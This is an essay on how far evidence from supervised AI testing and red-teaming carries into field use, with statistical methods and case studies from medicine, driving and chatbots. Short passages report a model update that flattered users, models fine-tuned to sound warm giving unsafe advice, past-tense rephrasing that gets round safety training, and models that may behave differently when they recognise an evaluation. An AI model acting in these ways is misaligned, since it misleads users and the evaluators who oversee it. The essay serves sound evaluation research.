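# What evidence should carry over when an AI system leaves a supervised testing phase

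## What is passed on when an AI system leaves supervised testing?

Before an AI system goes into general use, its developer usually puts it through a supervised testing phase, a period of use or testing with limits on time, users, tasks or autonomy, during which people watch and can intervene. For example, a hospital runs a diagnostic program for some months without letting doctors see its answers, a car company keeps a test driver behind the wheel, or an AI company gives a new model to its own staff before opening the service to everyone. When this phase ends, the system enters the field, meaning whatever conditions it works under from then on.

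An AI system leaves supervised testing with a record of scores, logs and failures, and sometimes a document from a regulator. Buyers, regulators and the developer's managers read this record as evidence of how the system will behave in the field. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from performance in a test to behaviour under conditions the test did not include. The quality of this inference depends first on what the testers could observe.

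### Forms of supervised testing

The cheapest form of evidence is the benchmark test, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can repeat it and compare two systems on the same items, but it covers only inputs that its designers thought of. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. One success proves that a failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users, who are not looking for that failure, will run into it.

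These methods can give different results for the same product. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025), the US government's institute for measurement and standards, tested chatbot applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and sessions in which people used them for everyday tasks. It scored each application on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. A meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in everyday use. The order was reversed for an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers, which scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, nearly all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and the everyday-use scores include users' own ratings, which fixed prompts cannot supply. NIST also warns against comparing one application's scores with another's, since the tasks differ,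 but the differences described here are between tests of the same application.

In a shadow run, the system receives live inputs in the place where it will be used, and its outputs are recorded but nobody acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. A British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used its shadow-run findings in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the outputs don't affect any patient's care, a shadow run can't show how using the system changes outcomes, which *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, calls the ultimate test of a medical model.

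In a pilot with human review, the system's outputs are used in real cases, but a person approves or corrects them first, as doctors did at the start of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Testers see real consequences, but these result from the system and the reviewer together. A regulatory sandbox is more a legal setting than a method. A regulator supervises testing for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, a sandbox comes with a plan and an exit record.

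Restricted release is the form of supervised testing closest to real-world use. A small group uses the system for its own purposes while the developer monitors it and can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that none of the company's existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access.

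### The five parts of a claim

The useful unit in any of these records is a claim that gives a result along with the system version, the test conditions, the measure used and the uncertainty. Suppose two clinics try out a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and the manager then reports that "the system passed its pilot".

| Part of the claim | What the pilot established | What the manager's sentence keeps |
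|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 2.3, with the instructions and settings in force in March | Nothing |
| Conditions | Weekday messages in English, with a nurse checking every rating | Nothing |
| Measure | Agreement with the nurse's final rating | Nothing |
| Result | 940 of 1,000 messages | "Passed" |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent confidence interval of about 92 to 95 per cent | Nothing |

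Each of the four lost parts could change a decision. The measure is agreement with a nurse who had already seen the program's rating, which is an easier test to pass than agreement with a nurse who had not. The version includes more than the model's name. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) defines the thing under test as a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and operating context. On conditions, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain of use is "part of the claim itself" rather than a detail to add after the evaluation. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which 1,000 messages arrived, so it does not cover how the program would perform at a third clinic with older patients.

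That last point is the difference between internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is right about the test itself. Here, that means the 940 agreements came from good sorting and not from nurses who clicked "accept" without reading. A result has external validity to the extent that it holds with other people, tasks and surroundings. A tightly controlled study can have strong internal validity but weak external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as informative about one configuration rather than about the effects of AI in general. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that applying a result beyond the test requires knowing both which conditions the system will meet and how its behaviour under them will differ from its behaviour in the test.

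### Five things that change at the boundary

**Inputs.** Distribution shift is a difference between testing and field use, either in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of one. The model in the study reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 (interval 0.85 to 0.95). AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a shadow run on 523 new kidneys, the AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

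The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for age and side moved the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the file format, because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 to 0.92 on a second set of new patients. Specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly cleared, was still lower at the end (0.52 to 0.54) than in the original test (0.69). The original claim, with its conditions attached, remained true because it covered only the original images in their original format, but few people would have thought to write down the format as a condition.

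In the other kind of shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. If surgeons began to operate on milder obstructions, for example, the right answer for the same scan would change. Chatbots pose a more basic problem, because nobody has a settled description of real-world use to compare the test with. What a user types next depends on the user, the interface and the chatbot's last reply, so *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes that any stated failure probability rests on substantive assumptions about future conversations.

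Testers know what to ask an AI system, but ordinary users may not. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2024 on ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. The same scenarios were then given to 1,298 people in Britain, some of whom were randomly assigned to use one of the models. Those participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and a control group, most of whom relied on internet search or their own knowledge, did better. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Newer models may well get more information from users, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. The greater concern for anyone relying on test records is that neither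 exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the drop.

**Supervision.** Some measures used in supervised testing can't be taken once the supervisor is gone. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have reported disengagements, which occur when automated driving stops and a human takes over. A car with no driver has none to report, so evidence about its safety has to come from other events. Lin and colleagues point to a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with benchmarks for human drivers. There is no simple way to convert a count of disengagements into a crash rate.

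Developers change a system when they retrain its model, rewrite its instructions, or add tools or memory. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated scores over those testers. The earlier version's good record was no safeguard against this problem, and the new version's record was misleading partly because OpenAI gave the testers' unease less weight than the scores.

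According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day. A failure can therefore be too rare to appear in a trial but still happen often after release, even if nothing else changes. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of the roughly 800 million users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have had about an even chance of including none of these people.

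Length of use matters within a single conversation too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the model's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and may weaken over long ones, so a test made of short exchanges would tend to make the product look safer than it is. Over months, users adapt and surroundings change, so *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats evidence as decaying at different rates for different systems.

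### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a combined effect it calls the "evaluation gap". The report is a synthesis of research, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the gap between test results and performance in use to the tests themselves. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, so the scores overstate its ability. Another part arises because people use models in more ways than test designers can foresee. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training. Their strongest example is a set of models that researchers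 fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. Anyone who received only the scores could not have told the two apart. Bengio and colleagues also cite medical models that had strong benchmark results but gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence because, without a failure rate, it shows only that such answers occurred.

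"Does not reliably predict" is a weaker statement than "does not predict". The report gives no general figure for the gap, and one would be surprising, since much of the kidney model's loss came from a file format and much of the medical chatbots' loss came from their users. The practical task is to work out which claims the gap affects in each case.

### The cost of carrying over too much or too little

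The familiar mistake is to carry over too much trust. Kwong and colleagues cite a widely adopted sepsis warning system that performed poorly when outside researchers checked it. Hospitals that wrongly trust such a system may be worse off than with none if staff watch patients less closely because of it.

Carrying over too little evidence also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. If the Toronto team had treated the AUROC of 0.50 as final, it would have discarded a model that mainly needed a different file format. The model is meant to spare some infants with swollen kidneys years of repeat ultrasounds and, in some cases, tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The problem is worse for rare harms. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes between driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. If developers had to restart the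 count after every software update, they would never finish, and a car safer than a human driver would stay in testing indefinitely.

Governments face the same trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They can act early on thin evidence and risk ineffective or harmful rules, or wait for better evidence while people remain exposed. For individual systems, Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the configuration it came from, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depended on the changed part. Nobody has yet tested whether organisations that keep such records make better decisions.

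## How much can a clean test record prove?

The evidence from supervised testing is often a report that nothing went wrong. Suppose a clinic tries a program on 250 cases, its reviewers find no failures, and its managers want to know what to expect over the next million cases. Statistics gives a definite answer if every case has the same chance of failure and no case affects another.

### The rule of three

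If the chance of failure in one case is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely when p is high, so it is evidence against high values of p. The usual cut-off, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

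Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. At a million uses a year, there could still be up to 12,000 failures.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a program that fails once in 1,000 cases, and so 1,000 times a year at this volume, would still have a 78 per cent chance of passing a 250-case test without a failure. The "95 per cent" means that a program with a failure rate above 1.2 per cent would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. It does not mean that the program has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

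### When failures are very rare

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The rule of three applies here too, with miles in place of cases. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take much longer, because the test would have to distinguish between two similar rates.

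| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20 per cent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

All these figures use 95 per cent confidence, and those in the last column also assume an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A few million miles of driving therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the crash rate but almost none about the death rate.

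Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars. In a mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the question was whether to allow mass operation in the first place, so a fleet of 100,000 cars can't supply the evidence for its own approval. Jones's point does hold for a car already on the road in large numbers. Strigini also accepted that the calculation's assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defended it as a best case, because a claim that fails even under those conditions is plainly too optimistic.

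Strigini had worked on the problem much earlier, for software in aircraft and industrial plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program that has not yet failed will keep running. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they calculated that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, a program has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of running cleanly for another million. The target in civil aviation was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

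An observer who already trusts the program can conclude more, but most of the confidence comes from that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can conclude from 1,000 clean hours that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if the observer put that chance at nearly 46 per cent before the test began. A good development method doesn't justify such a belief either. If five earlier projects that used the method all succeeded, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of success.

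Airliners are still certified to fly, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification can work because a regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and can then use that record to support the next six months of a larger one. Computers have also made long simulated tests cheap. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this, but pointed out that the simulator or the program that marks the results might then be wrong. The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford, so they also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

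### How far a clean result should move an opinion

A release decision usually depends on a comparison, such as whether a new model is as risky as the old one or only half as risky. Kaur sets up two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful outputs at an unacceptable rate p, or at a lower, acceptable rate rp. With r = 0.5, the acceptable model is half as risky. A clean result on n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

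Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold. For small p, ln Λ is about −np(1 − r), so pushing the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ takes

n ≥ −ln(τ)/(p(1 − r))

prompts. For a tenfold cut at a harm rate of 1 per cent, with r = 0.5, the approximation gives 461 and the exact formula 458. Several public benchmarks are larger than that. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

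At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, however, a clean run on 520 prompts gives a ratio of only 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower their probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 44 per cent. Cutting the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

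The threshold τ should depend on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, Kaur's rule sets τ at 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent. The harm rates are the weakest part of this calculation, because they are assumptions and developers have published few good estimates. The number of prompts also depends on r, which is how many times safer the acceptable model is than the unsafe one. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, the tenfold cut in the odds takes 458 prompts if r is 2 and 255 if r is 10.

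### One failure against a clean sheet

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio becomes (1/r)[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹. When r = 0.5, the failure doubles the odds and the other n − 1 clean answers lower them. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 1.54, compared with 0.77 for a clean record. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use to compare evidence, the single failure is 1.7 times as strong as the clean record. At a harm rate of 0.01 per cent, it is about 26 times as strong. The two are equally strong at about 0.13 per cent, and above that rate the clean record is stronger.

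At a harm rate of 1 per cent, an unacceptable model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure therefore favours the acceptable model, and by Kaur's formula this holds for any rate above roughly 0.27 per cent. A clean record is stronger evidence at those rates only because it favours the acceptable model more than a single failure does, so this last result doesn't show a clean record outweighing evidence that the model is unacceptable.

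For rare and severe harms, a single failure deserves more attention than hundreds of clean answers. A reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, whereas a clean test record is nearly as likely from a model that very rarely produces it as from one that never could.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Skilled red-teamers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts, but their success rate alone does not show how much evidence a failed attack provides. That depends on how differently the attack performs against unsafe and acceptable models. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts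 to match this at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

If the campaign instead succeeds against 90 per cent of both acceptable and unacceptable models, its attack success rate is just as impressive, but the ratio is 1 and its failure is no evidence of which kind of model was tested. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of unacceptable models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns cut the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than the reduction from one failure of the first campaign.

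To estimate the first of these rates, testers need to try the attack on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Even this figure will overstate how well the test works if the real model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

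### Giving cautious credit to earlier evidence

Engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road, from simulations, design checks and the history of similar vehicles, and it would be wasteful to ignore this knowledge. The ordinary Bayesian method can include it, but requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

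*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less from the assessor. The assessor states only the beliefs he or she can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the 275 million miles. Suppose engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, because a car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. The odds in the car's favour then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Raising them by that factor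 of 2.1 takes only 69 million clean miles. If the engineers can justify only 10 per cent confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, the factor is 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

So the method can require either less or more testing than the rule of three, depending on what the engineers knew beforehand. The requirement is much stricter once people have died. Supporting a death rate of 8.72 per billion miles after 43 deaths takes 78.9 billion miles, even with the 90 per cent prior confidence, compared with 6.4 billion for a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

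The same approach can carry evidence from one version or city to another. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles, and version B replaces it. Zhao and colleagues find that if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed because A's assessment rested on a direct belief about its design, whereas B's rests on the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor who has direct evidence about B's design should include it in the assessment.

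*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes the assessor's direct belief about the new setting. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones. If the car also has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84 to 90 per cent. More winter driving would add little, because it can't show whether summer is worse. The ratio of winter to summer scenarios depends on the chosen inputs, so it should not be applied to another system. But the method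 is a useful alternative to the usual practice, which the paper describes as reusing all the old evidence or none of it.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All the simple formulas assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides 520 by 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.6 to roughly 2 per cent. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts independence.

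For AI agents, one trial in the test may not correspond to one attempt in the field. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where testers start the agent at each stage ten times and it fails every time. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in the field before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The record covers at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in the field than it was in the test, which the test does not check.

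The test inputs must also represent those the system will receive in the field, because a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another unless something links the two sets.

Reviewers can also miss failures. If they notice only half, the bound from 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4 per cent. Some failures are hard to recognise even with a full recording. When a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, for instance, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even deliberately cautious claims can be too optimistic when logs record failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They assume that each failure was graded correctly, so grading errors would be an additional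 problem.

The result also depends on what testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with a broader one that also counts other failures to refuse and a still broader one that adds incoherent text. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1 per cent of the time, and the strict definition counts none of them.

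Finally, testers have to set the number of trials and the rule for passing before they see any results. Suppose a program fails in 1.2 per cent of cases. One batch of 250 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, but a team that runs ten batches has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. Repairing the program between batches doesn't solve this, because each repair creates a new version and may add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini could see only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which was to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

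## When does a result from one setting hold in another?

An error rate from supervised testing applies directly in the field only if the system meets the same kinds of cases there in the same proportions. This rarely happens, because testers pick convenient sites, willing users or deliberately hard inputs. Testers can sometimes adjust the rate to correct for the difference, as long as they know what differs and have recorded it.

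*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) gives the example of a heart disease prediction model built on patients admitted to Manchester hospitals. If the model works as well for patients admitted anywhere in the UK, a population that includes the Manchester patients, its performance generalises. If it works as well for people who visit their family doctor, a separate population, its performance is transportable. A release after a pilot often involves both, since the pilot's users stay and new kinds of users join.

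### Reweighting by case mix

Suppose an insurer tests a program that decides which claims to pay. It gets 1 per cent of routine claims wrong and 10 per cent of complex ones. In the test, 80 per cent of claims are routine and 20 per cent complex, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. In the field, half the claims are complex, so the rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. The overall error rate nearly doubles because the mix of claims has changed, even though the program is as accurate as before on each kind.

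The general formula is:

field error = sum over groups of (the group's error × the group's share of field cases)

When cases have too many characteristics to sort into groups, statisticians get the same result by weighting each test case by the share of such cases in the field divided by their share in the test. In this example, a routine claim counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and a complex one counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times.

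Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the equivalent formula for experiments. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment works in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z

The letter y stands for the outcome, z for the age group and do(x) for a treatment the experimenters assign. The asterisk marks New York. So researchers combine the results for each age group in Los Angeles with the age mix in New York. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim contributed a formal account of when it is justified. They cite Cole and Stuart's 2010 work on the related problem of samples drawn from one population by different criteria.

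Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) apply the idea to predictive models in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. They show how to estimate a model's error in a new population from test cases with known answers and field cases whose answers are unknown. They call a characteristic that affects how well a model performs, such as the complexity of an insurance claim, a "prediction error modifier". The method is useful to an insurer because it can count its complex claims long before anyone has checked whether the program decided them correctly.

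The adjusted figure is less certain than the original because it depends more heavily on the complex claims. If the insurer tested 1,000 claims, of which only 200 were complex, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the original 2.8 per cent and about 2 points for the adjusted 5.5 per cent.

### Choosing the groups

The formula assumes that each group has the same error rate in the test and in the field. Whether that is true depends on how the testers defined the groups. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the trial records language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the only difference between the cities is that New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the age mix is the same in both, so the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment and reweighting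 it by skill would make it wrong.

The insurer could make the same mistake with the length of claims. Suppose length doesn't affect the program's accuracy, but 80 per cent of complex claims in the test were long, compared with 20 per cent of routine ones. The error rate is then 5.5 per cent for long claims and about 1.5 per cent for short ones. Later the insurer lets customers dictate their claims, which raises the share of long ones from 32 to 64 per cent but leaves the mix of routine and complex claims unchanged. Reweighting by length predicts an error rate of 4.1 per cent, but the true rate is still 2.8 per cent.

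If the insurer has recorded only the length of claims, its data can't show whether they have become more complex or just wordier, so someone has to know why they got longer. Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and a square pointing to anything that may work differently in the new setting. Leaving out a square is a claim that the two settings share that mechanism. If every variable has a square, an experiment in one setting can't help predict the effect in the other. The diagram makes assumptions easier to criticise, which Pearl and Bareinboim suspect is why researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

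The characteristic that matters may also be one that few testers would think to record. For the Toronto kidney-scan model, it was the file format.

Groups that the system itself can change need extra care. For example, a chatbot that gives vague answers makes conversations longer, so a developer who groups results by conversation length can't use conversations with an older chatbot to estimate what share of conversations in the field will be of each length.

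### Cases nobody tested

Suppose that 10 per cent of the insurer's field claims are of a kind that never appeared in the test, such as fires in home batteries, and that the rest are split evenly between routine and complex. The familiar claims contribute 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 4.95 percentage points of error. The battery claims add nothing if the program gets them all right and 10 points if it gets them all wrong. So the total error is between about 5 and 15 per cent, and more data on routine and complex claims can't narrow that range much.

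The width of this range equals the untested share of cases. If only 1 per cent of claims were new, the range would be 1 percentage point wide, but an insurer with a million claims a year would still have 10,000 whose results it could not predict.

The insurer could assume that battery claims are no harder than other complex ones, which would lower the ceiling to about 6 per cent, but it has no evidence for that assumption. It would do better to test some battery claims. If the program handles 100 without a mistake, the rule of three puts its error rate on them below 3 per cent, and the ceiling falls to about 5.3 per cent. The insurer could also send battery claims to its staff, if the program can recognise them reliably. Chatbots have no such list of groups and shares, so forecasting a language model's behaviour requires other methods.

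### A safeguard against something users rarely did

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. One participant, TORTUS, makes software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The software's intended purpose is paperwork, so it exceeds that purpose if it adds its own diagnosis or treatment advice to a note. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says that both of the product's safeguards worked as designed in offline tests, but only one remained effective with real consultations.

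That safeguard, The Shell, compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites statements that the transcript doesn't support. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens text that clinicians type into a box beside the recording. The box is for relevant facts that nobody said aloud, but someone could also use it to ask for a diagnosis.

TORTUS describes the tests in its own chapter of MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). For the offline test, it used simulated consultations and entered a prompt in the box every time. One prompt asked for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. For the live test, it built a shadow run that processed real consultations with each safeguard on or off.

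To measure out-of-scope content, the company split each note into short passages and looked for those without support in the consultation. A language model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If any passage could, the company counted the whole note as out of scope.

| Safeguards switched on | Out-of-scope notes, simulated | Out-of-scope notes, live | Out-of-scope passages per note, live |
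|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 2.8% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |

According to MHRA's programme report, the live rate fell from about 39 per cent to 20 per cent with "guardrails" active. The case study shows that the 20 per cent is for both safeguards together, and that with The Shell alone the rate was slightly lower, at 17 per cent. The fall is therefore consistent with the report's finding that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect.

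The 30 per cent figure for the Context Guardrail alone is harder to explain and may be a misprint. It implies a drop of 9 points, but the share of out-of-scope passages hardly changed, and the company's statistical model of 580 live consultations found no significant effect (p = 0.36). The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share, so a share of 30 per cent should give 0.46. The case study prints 0.49, which fits a share of about 40 per cent, while the other seven shares all match their standard deviations. If the true figure is about 40 per cent, the Context Guardrail had no measurable effect in the live run.

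Reweighting gives a similar result. The Context Guardrail reduced out-of-scope notes by 14 points when every consultation included a test prompt. In the live run, clinicians typed something in only 15 per cent of consultations, and TORTUS says they rarely tried to manipulate the system. Even if the guardrail helped as much in all of those consultations as it had offline, the overall drop would be 0.15 × 14, or about 2 points.

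The offline result is still evidence that the Context Guardrail helps when someone types a prompt it was built to stop, and the live run doesn't show otherwise. TORTUS recommends it as protection against rare, deliberate misuse. The claim that it makes ordinary notes noticeably better does not carry over to live use.

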